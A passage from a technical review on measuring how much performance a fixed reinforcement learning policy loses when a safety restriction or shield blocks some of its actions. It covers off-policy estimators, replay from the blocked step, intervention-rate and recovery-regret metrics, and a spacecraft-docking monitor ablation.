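Importance weighting treats each episode as a whole, so the log has to contain rare episodes such as one where the robot turns back four times. But if the fourth visit to the junction works just like the first, the log doesn't need to include four turns back in a row. It contains about 870 turns back and 217 lift rides, which is ample evidence of where each action leads.

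With a *learned model*, the operator uses the log to estimate the probabilities of the next states and the average reward for each state and action, then runs the restricted policy inside the model. In the robot's building, an action taken in a given state always has the same result, so one example of each action in each state is enough. The model therefore reproduces the exact answers, a return of 7 without a deadline and a success rate of 59% with one, from the same log that was worth two episodes under importance weighting.

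*Fitted Q evaluation* reaches the same result without simulating episodes. It starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly updates the value of each logged action to

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow \text{average of}\;\Big[r+\sum_{a'}\pi_R(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $r$ is the logged reward and $s'$ the state that followed. The log supplies what happened after the action, and the restricted policy supplies what the robot would do next. Starting from the old value of the junction, 18.76, and updating S and then the junction in each round, the junction's value goes to 16.6, 14.9 and 13.5, and eventually settles at 8, the exact figure. In larger problems a neural network or another regression takes the place of the averages.

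Both methods assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If the lift was slower at busy times and the log didn't record the time, the model would average over busy and quiet times, which the restricted robot might encounter in different proportions. Both methods also produce estimates for actions that don't appear in the log, without marking them as guesses.

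*Doubly robust* estimators add a correction to the model. For a single decision,

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat q(s_i,\pi_R)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the model's prediction for the restricted policy, and the second is a weighted average of the model's errors on the logged actions. These errors average out to zero if the model is right, and the second term cancels the model's bias if the weights are right, which they are when the log records the action probabilities. Over many decisions, however, the variance of the weights carries over to the correction. The log also contains no errors for actions the policy never took, so the estimate for those actions relies on the model alone.

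Another method applies the weights to individual visits instead of whole histories. The restricted robot visits the junction 5 times per trip and the original 1.087 times, a ratio of 4.6. Multiplying this by the factor of 10 for an allowed action gives every logged turn back or lift ride a weight of 46. The weighted log then gives four turns back and one lift ride per trip, which is correct for the restricted robot. The weights no longer multiply from one visit to the next, but the operator has to estimate the ratio of visits from the log, which requires the same assumption about the state.

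Some evaluations avoid long products of weights by weighting each decision separately. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this for the tool choices of a deployed coaching agent and makes no claim about long-run value. Using this method for the robot would repeat the error of using the old visit counts and put the loss at 2.34 instead of 10.76.

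### How the estimators compare in tests

Two comparisons of estimators from 2026 give very different rankings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* applied seven estimators to a simulated programme of home visits with five possible family states. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* used four sets of language-model tasks, including web shopping and household chores in a text-based world. In that paper, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made a series of worse versions of each agent by mixing in random actions, then checked whether each estimator put the versions in the right order.

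| Estimator | Typical error as a multiple of the true return, 64 decisions | Mean rank correlation, language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.85 | −0.61 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Doubly robust | 1.24 | −0.15 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Learned model of the text environment | not tested | 0.82 |

Fitted Q evaluation was nearly always right on the home-visit problem because five states are few enough to tabulate. In such problems it gives the same answer as a learned model. In the survey's test with a deliberately wrong model, 16 decisions and 500 episodes, its estimates were biased, with a typical error of 0.41 in units of return. A doubly robust estimator with the same wrong model and correct weights had almost no bias, but its typical error was 0.78. More logs would reduce the doubly robust estimator's error, while the error of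 fitted Q evaluation would stay near the size of its bias.

In the agent tests, the ratios between policies spanned up to 30 orders of magnitude, and plain importance sampling tended to reverse the true order. The weighted version scored 0.48, but this overstates its accuracy, since Liu and colleagues attribute some of its positive scores to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Restricting a model is a smaller change than switching between models, as they did, so the weights should be less extreme. Their learned model ranked policies much more accurately, though most of the comparisons involved only five policies. Ranking policies is also easier than estimating the size of the loss, which is what the operator needs, and an estimator can rank policies correctly while still getting the size of the loss badly wrong.

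Estimators fail for different reasons, so researchers sometimes report several. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimates for treatment policies learned from patient records. Agreement between a learned model's estimate and a weighted estimate is reassuring only if the log covers the actions in question.

### Withdrawn options in health studies

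HeartSteps, a phone-based exercise trial, comes close to a real restriction evaluated from logs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the app decided five times a day for 42 days whether to suggest activity, and it did so with probability 0.6 when the participant was available. Liao and colleagues used the records of 37 participants to estimate what three other policies would have achieved: always sending a suggestion, sending one only when the participant was at home or work, and never sending one.

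The second policy adds a restriction to the first. Blocking suggestions elsewhere changed the estimated reward, the logarithm of steps in the next half hour, from 3.127 to 3.155. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.161 to 0.217, so the data are compatible with a modest loss or a modest gain. Blocking the remaining suggestions as well reduced steps by an estimated 55 per decision, or 22% of the average, but the interval for this estimate also included zero. Because suggestions were randomised, the log contained every action the three policies could choose. The analysis weighted visits to states because weighting whole histories would have been impractical, since hardly anyone goes six weeks without a suggestion by chance.

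Clinical trials raise the same question when patients change drugs. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* estimates how long lung-cancer patients would have survived if the control group had not switched treatment. *Adjustment for treatment changes in epilepsy trials* defines a version of the question that is even closer to an action restriction, in which patients cannot switch to one named drug but every other treatment change happens as it would have. Doctors may switch patients for unrecorded reasons, which can bias such estimates. The operator of a trained policy can avoid this problem by logging everything the policy receives as input.

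### Replay from the blocked step

If a simulator is available, the operator can use the log in another way. Until the policy first chooses a blocked action, the restriction has changed nothing, so the logged episode up to that step is also a valid start for a restricted one. The replay then goes as follows:

1. Find the first blocked action in the logged episode.
2. Restore the simulator to the state just before it.
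3. Apply the replacement rule.
4. Let the fixed policy finish the episode with the restriction on, and score the result.

An episode without a blocked action keeps its logged score. The unweighted average over all episodes estimates the restricted policy's return. For the robot, 98% of episodes need a replay, and 10,000 episodes give the success rate with a standard error of about half a percentage point. The method also works for deterministic policies and new backup actions, because the simulator supplies the data missing from the log.

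Simulation, unlike importance weighting, requires an accurate model of everything that happens between the blocked action and the final score. For a car, this includes how other drivers respond when it brakes instead of merging.

Software agents are easier to replay because their environment is also software. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) resets a team of language-model agents to a recorded point, inserts a different message and runs only the remaining steps. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) restarts logged coding-agent runs 30% or 70% of the way through with a different model. It restores the state by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment. In 707 of 708 restarted runs, every repeated command returned the same success or error code as before.

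Each branch had a control, in which the original model continued from the same point. Even at a sampling temperature of zero, which should make a model repeat itself, the smaller of the two models departed from its own log in more than 90% of controls, and the larger in about half. Without controls, an operator comparing individual episodes would attribute these differences to the restriction. None of the 359 controls changed whether the task succeeded, but the agents solved at most 3% of tasks, so few controls could have turned a success into a failure.

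Gonuguntla also tested a shortcut that predicts the result from existing logs without running the branch. Its predictions matched the real outcome at least 97% of the time because nearly every run failed. It was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real branch was a success. The equivalent shortcut for a restriction would be to delete the blocked call and assume the rest of the logged episode would have happened anyway.

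*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for tool-using agents, uses branches that change a recorded episode, and blocking is one of the possible changes. It labels each branch as executed, validated by fixed checks, or only estimated, and reports the three kinds separately. An operator who has replayed some episodes and predicted the rest should also label the two kinds of result and report them separately.

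## Vehicles with a backup controller: what intervention counts measure

Replaying logged episodes requires a simulator, which researchers who work on vehicles usually have. They can run the restricted policy as often as they like and measure its return directly. Many also report how often the restriction intervened. Two restrictions that intervene equally often can reduce return by vastly different amounts, so a low figure does not by itself show that a restriction did little harm, although under certain conditions it does limit the loss.

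### Braking when no safe stop would remain

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, pairs a policy with a backup controller that brings the vehicle to a safe rest. For a car, the backup may just brake hard. Before every action, the restriction runs a recoverability check:

1. Compute the state that the policy's proposed action would lead to.
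2. From that state, simulate the backup controller for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated vehicle comes to a safe rest without passing through an unsafe state, execute the policy's action.
4. Otherwise, execute the backup controller's action for one step, then start again from the new state.

Suppose a car is 26 metres from a wall and moving at 10 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The policy proposes holding this speed for another second, which would leave 16 metres, so the check allows it. A second later the policy proposes the same again. That would leave only 6 metres, so the restriction brakes instead. After one second of braking, the car is 8.5 metres from the wall, moving at 5 metres per second, and needs only 2.5 metres to stop. If the policy now proposes holding this lower speed, the check allows it. The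 next check fails, so the restriction brakes again and the car stops one metre from the wall.

The car stays safe because every approved action leaves it able to stop. If the next action fails the check, the car can still use the stop found in the previous check. This argument requires an accurate model of how the vehicle moves and a safe starting state. If $N$ is too small, the check fails even where the car has room to stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes the choice of $N$ as a trade-off between saving computing time and avoiding unnecessary blocks.

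The car is now safe but may never move forward again, because the policy keeps outputting the same forward action and the check keeps rejecting it. A policy that accounted for the wall would have steered around it much earlier.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, tested a backup controller that stops the robot, using a policy trained without any restriction. In one small grid world, a fixed obstacle blocked the route the policy had learned, and the robot stopped in front of it and never reached the goal. In another, a gate on the route stayed shut until the third step. The robot waited for it to open and still took the fastest possible route, while a policy retrained with the gate in place took 35% more steps than necessary on average. Going around would have been faster than waiting if the gate had stayed shut until step seven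 or later.

### Ways of counting interventions

The per-step intervention rate is the share of steps at which the restriction changes the action. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) computes it for each episode and then averages over episodes. With $n$ episodes, $T_i$ steps in episode $i$, and $m_{i,t}=1$ when the restriction changes the action at step $t$,

$$\text{per-step rate}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}m_{i,t}.$$

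When episodes vary in length, the average of their intervention rates can differ from the pooled rate, which is total interventions divided by total steps. If a 10-step episode has five interventions and a 90-step episode has none, the averaged rate is 25% and the pooled rate is 5%. Both rates also give little weight to rare but serious interventions. One intervention in a trip of 1,000 steps is a rate of 0.1%, whether it delays the vehicle by a second or sends it down a road with no exit.

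The share of episodes with at least one intervention shows how many trips the restriction affected, but it counts a trip with one brief correction the same as a trip that ended at the wall. The number of interventions per episode distinguishes the two, but a stuck vehicle adds an intervention at every step until the episode ends, so the total then depends largely on the time limit.

When actions are numbers, researchers can also measure the size of the correction. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) reports the root-mean-square change in the action as a percentage of the largest action allowed. This distinguishes a slight turn of the wheel from an emergency stop, but it does not measure where the correction sends the vehicle, which can substantially affect task success. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compares two filters for robot arms.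 One slows the arm along the policy's planned path, while the other pushes it off that path, often into situations that the policy handles badly. The filter that kept to the path had a 37% higher success rate.

All these figures also depend on how easily the restriction is triggered. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* therefore recommends reporting them with the detector's settings.

### Recovery regret

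A better measure would include how much each intervention costs. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define one called recovery regret:

$$RR=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{backup}}(s)\,\big(V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi_{\text{backup}}(s))\big)\Big].$$

- $\rho$ is the distribution of states that the restricted policy visits, with later steps given less weight. A state that the vehicle keeps returning to counts for more.
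- $\mathbf{1}_{\text{backup}}(s)$ is 1 if the backup controller takes over in state $s$ and 0 if the policy keeps control.
- $V^*(s)$ is the best return achievable from $s$.
- $Q^*(s,\pi_{\text{backup}}(s))$ is the return from taking the backup's action once and acting as well as possible from then on.

The difference between the last two is the task performance lost by taking one backup action. The regret from braking is small if a perfect driver could pull away again at once, and large if braking means missing a gap that won't reopen. However, this definition assumes perfect behaviour after the backup action, but control returns to the policy whose action was just replaced.

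Banerjee and colleagues replace plain braking with a planner to reduce recovery regret. When the policy's action fails the check, the planner searches five steps ahead, using only states from which the vehicle could still stop safely. It adds up the rewards along each route and uses the policy's value estimates for everything beyond the fifth step. If it finds no route, the vehicle brakes as before. They prove that, with enough computation and under mild assumptions, the planner's recovery regret shrinks exponentially as it searches further ahead.

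They compared the two backups on 13 simulated benchmarks, five with fixed surroundings and eight with moving obstacles or rotating gates. The planner-based version intervened 76% less often than plain braking. They also report that it earned 29% higher returns, but the increase seems to be about 41%. The returns in their results add up to 276.3 with the planner and 196.6 with plain braking, so 29% is how much less plain braking earned.

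The totals suggest that fewer interventions go with higher returns. Individual benchmarks are less tidy:

| Benchmark | Interventions per episode, braking | Return, braking | Interventions per episode, planner | Return, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacle, harder placement | 0 | −1.8 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Moving obstacles, vehicle accelerates in any direction | 144.1 | −1.3 | 9.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, vehicle with two driven wheels | 144.9 | 6.3 | 105.2 | 7.4 |
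| Two thick rotating walls, vehicle accelerates in any direction | 239.8 | −0.9 | 24.2 | 13.0 |

With braking, the two moving-obstacle benchmarks had almost the same number of interventions, but one return was negative and the other was close to the planner's. At the fixed obstacle, neither version intervened by the end of training, yet their returns differed by 22 points.

These policies all trained with the restriction in place, so the benchmarks do not measure how adding it affects a fixed policy. The planner helped both by choosing better actions during interventions and by giving the policy good examples to learn from. A fixed policy would get only the first benefit. Unexpectedly, interventions with plain braking often became more frequent during training, because the policy learned to head straight for the goal and ran into the obstacles in between.

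Another problem with a planner added after training is that it would rely on the policy's value estimates, which date from before the restriction. For the delivery robot, whose usual route by the stairs is now blocked, those old values are higher for turning back than for taking the lift, so a planner that looked only one decision ahead would turn back. One that looked three decisions ahead would choose the lift, because the reward lost by walking back and forth over those three decisions outweighs the error in the old values.

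### Recovery regret for the delivery robot

The definition needs two changes before it can be compared with the robot's adaptation loss. First, the average number of visits per trip replaces $\rho$, because the robot's rewards are undiscounted. Second, the best return must be the best one achievable under the restriction. If the stairs still counted as available, taking the lift from the junction would have a regret of 3 and turning back only 2, even though the lift is the best action left.

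Turning back has a regret of 1 relative to the restricted optimum, and taking the lift has none. Resampling's adaptation loss of 9 consists of 4 from the junction, where the stairs are blocked, and 5 from walking there. The restriction never blocks an action at the starting point, so intervention counts don't reflect the loss of 5.

Even the 4 is slightly too high for recovery regret, because the policy turns back on its own on 8% of its five visits per trip, which accounts for 0.4 of the 4. The remaining 3.6 comes from decisions that the restriction changed.

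The other replacement rules for the junction show how little the usual rates reveal:

| When the policy draws the stairs | Decisions changed | Trips with a change | Changes per trip | Recovery regret per trip | Adaptation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lift | 45% | 98% | 0.98 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Resample | 45% | 98% | 4.5 | 3.6 | 9 |
| Go back | 45% | 98% | 45 | 45 | 99 |

The per-step intervention rate and the share of trips affected are the same under all three rules, while the adaptation loss varies by a factor of more than 80. The size of the correction is also the same, because each rule moves the same 90% of probability away from the stairs. The number of changes per trip ranks the rules correctly, but only because blocks cause extra laps and each extra lap brings another block. In the earlier hallway example, a restriction blocked five moves per trip without reducing task performance.

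Recovery regret is zero when the lift replaces the stairs, but an adaptation loss of 1.17 remains. Recovery regret also understates the value of a better backup. Switching from resampling to the lift saves 7.83 points per trip, because the robot stops looping and no longer walks from the starting point to the junction five times. An operator going by resampling's recovery regret of 3.6 might expect perfect replacement actions to save only that much.

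### When few interventions do limit the loss

The whole loss comes from episodes in which the restriction fires. Let $q$ be the share of such episodes, and suppose that every return lies between $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$. Then

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_R)|\le q\,(G_{\max}-G_{\min}).$$

A shadow run estimates $q$ without bias, because everything up to the first block is the same whether or not the restriction is enforced. If a shadow run flags 1% of trips, enforcement can't change the success rate by more than one percentage point, apart from sampling error. This bound makes the share of affected episodes worth recording, even though the share doesn't measure what happens after the first block. The bound is almost useless for the robot, because 98% of its trips are affected.

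*Back on Track* (2026) illustrates both situations. Its filter takes over when a robot policy stops making progress, so it isn't a hazard restriction, but the same bound applies. On a task where the policy already succeeded 98% of the time, the filter fired in 5 of 300 trials, so the number of successes could have changed by at most five. It rose by one. On the hardest task, the filter fired in 211 trials, which allowed a large change in either direction, and the number of successes rose by 62. Across all tasks, the filter turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures, a difference that an intervention count doesn't distinguish.

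*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a restriction that steers the policy gradually. The restriction enforces requirements such as repeatedly returning to a certain area. Each time the policy doesn't take an action that would help meet the requirement, the restriction makes that action slightly more likely, and an enforcement setting controls how quickly the probability rises. The theorem states that for any margin, however small, some setting keeps the discounted return within that margin of the original policy's.

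The proof first shows that, if enforcement is weak enough, any opening stretch of an episode that is still compatible with the requirement becomes at most slightly less likely. Because later rewards are discounted more heavily, a long enough opening stretch determines nearly all of the return.

The theorem assumes that the requirement can still be met from every state, which is false if a hazardous action leads to a state where it no longer can be. The enforcement also has to be adjustable, but a ban on the stairs cuts the probability of taking them from 90% to zero, with no weaker setting in between. The result for discounted returns doesn't apply to the robot's undiscounted returns, which every extra lap lowers by as much as the first.

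The result about opening stretches holds for the robot, since every route that avoids the stairs becomes more likely after the block. But the theorem doesn't cover the 98% of trips that used the stairs, which the block eliminates. The 2025 version of *Follow the STARs* limits a related bound, on the average size of the changes, to cases where the original policy takes none of the forbidden actions. For cases where some states are unsafe, both versions suggest training the policy inside the safe region first. That is sensible for a hazard known in advance, but a policy already in use would have to be retrained.

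The experiments also show that how much reward is lost to enforcement depends on the environment. Anand and colleagues ran 383 grid worlds in which a robot collected rewards in one region and had to keep visiting another. Stronger enforcement produced more visits and lower average reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the two regions were far apart.

In a further test, a simulated lunar lander was trained to touch down safely anywhere, and restrictions were then added without retraining. The unrestricted policy landed on a randomly placed pad in 10.5% of 200 runs. A restriction that only prevented the lander from leaving the area or landing off the pad raised this to 31%, but successful landings took 8,082 steps on average, up from 5,868. A restriction that also steered the lander toward the pad raised the success rate to 87% and cut the average to 4,650 steps.

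### Intervention rates beside success rates

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) reports both figures for fixed controllers. The filters take a written constraint, such as an instruction to avoid a milk box, and override the controller of a simulated robot arm when a learned model predicts a violation. They sample candidate actions and substitute the one closest to the original among those the model predicts are safe. The controllers do not use the constraint. Some filters handle a single constraint each, while a general filter handles all of them. Each result covers 50 scenes.

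| Task | Filter and its input | Steps changed | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block past obstacles | Single-constraint, exact positions | 17.7% | 100% | 62% |
| Move a block past obstacles | General, exact positions | 8.8% | 100% | 60% |
| Wipe a patch of dirt | General, camera images | 12.5% | 62% | 6.4% |
| Stack three blocks in order | General, camera images | 31.6% | 0% | 52% |

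On the first task, one filter intervened twice as often as the other, but success was practically the same. On the second task, where success means the share of dirt removed, changing an eighth of the steps reduced success to almost nothing. The highest intervention rate in the table came with a large improvement in success. The researchers had placed the blocks so that the unfiltered controller always reached for the wrong one, so it could succeed only if the filter intervened. With 50 scenes, a gap of a few points between two filters could easily be due to chance, but the changes on the last two tasks are far too large for that.

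A very high intervention rate can still be informative. Goodall tested a recovery-based shield on a simulated hopping robot that earns a bonus for staying upright and more for moving forward. The return was exactly 1,000, which is the full survival bonus for 1,000 steps and close to the best competing method's average of 1,005. Return alone would not show that the learned policy contributed nothing, but the intervention rate does, because the backup controller acted at every step.

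The published rates for Tabbara and colleagues' obstacle task don't show whether the filter improved safe success. Without a filter, the arm always finished but hit a forbidden object in 76% of scenes, so its safe success rate was 24%. With the general filter in the table, it finished in 60% of scenes and hit a forbidden object in 46%. Its safe success rate could then be anywhere from 14% to 54%, depending on how often it both hit an object and failed to finish.

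## Spacecraft docking: comparison with policies trained under the same restriction

Running a policy in a simulator with and without a restriction gives the total loss. Splitting that total into unavoidable loss and adaptation loss also requires the restricted optimum, which more runs of the fixed policy cannot provide. The operator can compute it exactly in a small problem, but in larger ones the usual substitute is a new policy trained under the restriction. A large study of simulated spacecraft docking shows where that substitute works and how it can mislead.

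### Computing the restricted optimum, or bounding it

*Value iteration* finds the best achievable return from every state. It starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best that one allowed action can achieve:

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_{a:\,m(s,a)=1}\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The only change from the ordinary method is that the maximum leaves out blocked actions. For the delivery robot with the stairs blocked, the updates are

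$$V(\mathrm{S})\leftarrow\max(-1+V(\mathrm{J}),\,16),\qquad V(\mathrm{J})\leftarrow\max(-1+V(\mathrm{S}),\,16).$$

The best values with the stairs open are 18 at S and 19 at J. Starting from these values, the first round gives 18 and 17, the second 16 and 17, and the third 16 and 16, after which the values stop changing. The value at S matches the restricted optimum found earlier. If the task has a deadline, the number of steps left has to be part of the state, because the best action can depend on it.

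This is already impractical for a docking spacecraft, which has six continuous state variables, three for position and three for velocity. Dividing each into 100 intervals would give a trillion states.

The alternative is to train a new policy $\pi'$ under the restriction and score it with the restriction on. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the new policy's return is only a lower bound on the restricted optimum. The unrestricted optimum is an upper bound, because removing actions can't raise the best return. This puts limits on both parts of the loss:

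$$J(\pi')-J(\pi_R)\;\le\;\text{adaptation loss}\;\le\;J^*-J(\pi_R),$$
$$J(\pi)-J^*\;\le\;\text{unavoidable loss}\;\le\;J(\pi)-J(\pi').$$

Suppose retraining produced a robot that walks to the junction and takes the lift, for a return of 15. The adaptation loss would then lie between 8 and 11 (the true value is 9), and the unavoidable loss between −0.24 and 2.76 (the true value is 1.76). When the unrestricted optimum is unknown, an upper limit such as 100% success can replace it.

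The return of any policy that obeys the restriction is a valid lower bound on the best return achievable under it, however the operator obtained the policy. The operator should use the highest such return. For a single task, a solvability witness, which is a recorded solution under the restriction, also provides a lower bound. If the operator picks the best of many candidates, it needs to test that policy again on new episodes, because chance probably raised its return a little in the first set.

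Training under the restriction optimizes the right objective. Oh (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proves that an optimal policy for the filtered problem, run through the same filter, matches the long-run return of the best safe policy, provided the filter is permissive enough. In practice, training stops short of that optimum, usually by an unknown amount.

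### Docking under a speed limit

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents in 88 configurations, with ten random seeds for each. Most of them learned to dock one spacecraft with another, either in a plane or in three dimensions. The craft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres away. It docks if it comes within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second, and crashes if it arrives faster. A safety monitor enforces a speed limit that tightens as the craft gets closer:

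$$v\le 0.2+0.00205\,d,$$

with speed $v$ in metres per second and distance $d$ in metres. At 20 metres the limit is still 0.24, so a craft can obey it all the way in and then crash.

The researchers built four versions of the monitor, combining two ways to check the agent's action with two ways to respond when it fails. The explicit versions use a formula set in advance to define which states are safe, while the implicit versions simulate a backup controller, much like the recoverability check for the car approaching a wall. When an action fails the check, a "simplex" monitor hands control to the backup controller, and an "ASIF" monitor makes the smallest correction that keeps the craft safe.

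After training, each agent flew 100 test episodes with the monitor on and 100 with it off. The table gives success rates for agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Some agents had trained without the monitor, either with no penalty for speeding or with one. The last column shows the best result from three ways of training with the monitor on.

| Task and monitor | No penalty: off | No penalty: on | Penalty: off | Penalty: on | Trained with monitor: on |
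|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 47.4% | 59.6% | 68.3% | 67.2% | 88.2% |
| 2D, explicit ASIF | 37.1% | 61.0% | 69.2% | 68.3% | 95.7% |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 26.6% | 73.4% | 92.7% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| 2D, implicit ASIF | 19.8% | 48.7% | 75.5% | 78.1% | 96.1% |
| 3D, explicit simplex | 23.2% | 28.2% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 93.6% |
| 3D, explicit ASIF | 28.1% | 43.8% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
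| 3D, implicit simplex | 27.1% | 35.2% | 78.8% | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| 3D, implicit ASIF | 25.5% | 2.6% | 79.6% | 3.4% | 2.9% |

For the agents that were never penalized in training, switching the monitor on raised success in seven of the eight cases. In the 2D task with the implicit simplex monitor, success rose from 26.6% to 73.4%. With the monitor off, these agents flew too fast, breaking a speed limit on 144 of the 321 steps in an average episode. The best monitor-trained agents reached 92.0%, and success cannot exceed 100%, so retraining with the monitor on would have added between 18.6 and 26.6 points, which is the adaptation loss. The unavoidable loss lies between −73.4 and −65.4 points, where a negative loss is a gain.

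For the agents trained with a penalty, the monitor changed success by less than three points in every case but the last. These differences may be chance. In the 3D task, success was 1.2 points higher with the explicit simplex monitor on, but the monitor never intervened in 1,000 episodes with these agents, so the difference must come from chance variation in the test episodes. The 1.7-point drop under the 2D implicit simplex monitor, which intervened only 0.6 times per episode, is only slightly larger and may also be chance.

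Neither group closely resembles a good policy placed under an unforeseen restriction. The unpenalised agents docked badly even without the monitor. The penalised agents were trained to avoid the behaviour that the monitor later blocked, so their small drops in performance are poor evidence of how much a policy that relies on that behaviour would lose.

The newer docking problem in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) would be a harder test, because a forbidden sphere lies between the spacecraft and its target and a direct flight would cross it. A filter can slightly adjust the thrust of a policy trained by imitation, which helps keep the craft out of the sphere, but a poor enough policy can still miss the dock.

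The table gives plain success, not safe success, so an unmonitored craft can exceed the velocity limit for most of the flight and still count as successful. This makes the "off" columns look better than they should. The return, by contrast, includes a deduction of at least 0.1 for each step above the limit. Under the 2D implicit simplex monitor, the unpenalised agents' return rose from −22.1 to 1.7, and much of that gain came from avoiding these deductions.

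### When retraining gives a useless bound

In the last row of the table, the fixed policies that had been penalized fell from 80% to 3%, but the agents trained with that row's monitor did no better. A low score after retraining can mean that training failed or that the restriction makes the task nearly impossible, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

According to the intervention counts, the 3D implicit ASIF monitor changed the action at practically every step. Three groups of agents, trained in three different ways, had the same average return to four decimal places, the same episode length and the same success rate. The monitor was evidently controlling the spacecraft regardless of what the agents chose. If so, 3% success is close to the best that any policy could achieve with this monitor, and nearly all of the loss is unavoidable. Other monitors enforcing the same speed limit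 in the same task left success near 90%, so the loss comes from how this monitor enforced the limit rather than from the limit itself.

In the 3D task with the explicit simplex monitor, agents trained with the monitor but without a penalty for triggering it learned poorly, docking only 59.8% of the time. Penalised agents trained without the monitor docked 89.9% of the time with it on. Treating the first group as the restricted optimum would therefore give an adaptation loss of −30 points, which is impossible because no policy can outperform the optimum under the same restriction. Adding a penalty for interventions raised the monitor-trained agents' success rate to 93.6%, which gives a usable lower bound of 3.7 points on the adaptation loss.

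The choice of algorithm also affects performance. Hamilton and colleagues repeated the docking experiments with SAC, another standard algorithm, using reward values that had been chosen with PPO in mind. The SAC agents hardly ever docked, with or without a monitor. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where PPO did worse than another algorithm. Its agents choose both a control signal and how long to hold it, aiming to act as rarely as is safe, and a shield overrides risky choices. On a pendulum, PPO's best average interval was about 0.09 seconds, against 0.40 for DQN, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. It seems sensible to retrain with at least two algorithms before calling a loss unavoidable.

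How the restriction operates during training also affects the result. Krasowski and colleagues trained agents to hover a simulated quadrotor and compared masking (their name for what a pre-shield does), replacement with a random allowed action, and projection. Across five algorithms with ten seeds each, agents trained with replacement earned the highest average reward. Adding a penalty for triggering the restriction raised average reward under both replacement and projection above that of agents trained with no restriction. Since a restriction can't raise the best achievable return, the unrestricted agents must have fallen short of the best return available to them.

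An operator can train a policy without the replacement rule that will be used in deployment. If the trained policy takes only allowed actions, its return is a valid lower bound on the best return possible under the restriction, however it was trained. Retraining can also use methods other than reinforcement learning, such as imitating more varied demonstrations for robot arms.

### Ten agents are a small sample

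Each success rate in the docking study is an average over 1,000 episodes from only ten agents. Agents that differ only in their random seed can behave very differently, so the large number of episodes doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate.

The published spread doesn't reveal by how much. Hamilton and colleagues report success as, for example, 0.34 ± 0.47, and take the large second figure as a sign that some agents learned to rely on the monitor and others didn't. But for outcomes that are either 0 or 1, the standard deviation depends only on the average $p$:

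$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}=\sqrt{0.34\times0.66}=0.47.$$

The average success rate is the same whether all ten agents succeed on a third of their episodes or a third of the agents always succeed and the rest always fail. Its standard error is about 1.5 percentage points in the first case and about 15 in the second.

The "off" columns of the table provide better evidence. The unpenalised agents trained without any monitor, so the four 2D batches should differ only by chance. Their success rates ranged from 19.8% to 47.4%, and those of the penalised 2D agents from 68.3% to 92.7%. The 3D batches were much closer together. Comparisons between 2D agents from different rows, or between one batch of fixed agents and one batch of retrained ones, can therefore be off by 20 points or more. Comparing the same agents with the monitor on and off is safer, because a weak batch lowers both figures.

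An operator usually has one policy and needs the result for that policy, whereas the average over seeds describes what the training method tends to produce. When retraining to find a lower bound, several seeds are useful mainly because the best one gives the tightest bound.

### Agents that come to rely on the monitor

Performance can also drop when a restriction that a policy trained under is removed. In 2D docking with the implicit simplex monitor, agents that had trained with the monitor and without a penalty succeeded on 92% of episodes with it on and 34% with it off. With the implicit ASIF monitor, success fell from 96% to 19%. These agents had learned to fly with the monitor limiting their speed.

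Not all agents became dependent on a monitor. On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, most did equally well with or without one. In the 3D task with the implicit simplex monitor, agents penalized for each intervention succeeded in 89% of episodes with the monitor and 92% without it. In the 2D task, with the same penalty, agents succeeded in 73% of episodes with the monitor and 46% without it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent, that a penalty makes this less likely, and that the random seed strongly affects whether it happens.

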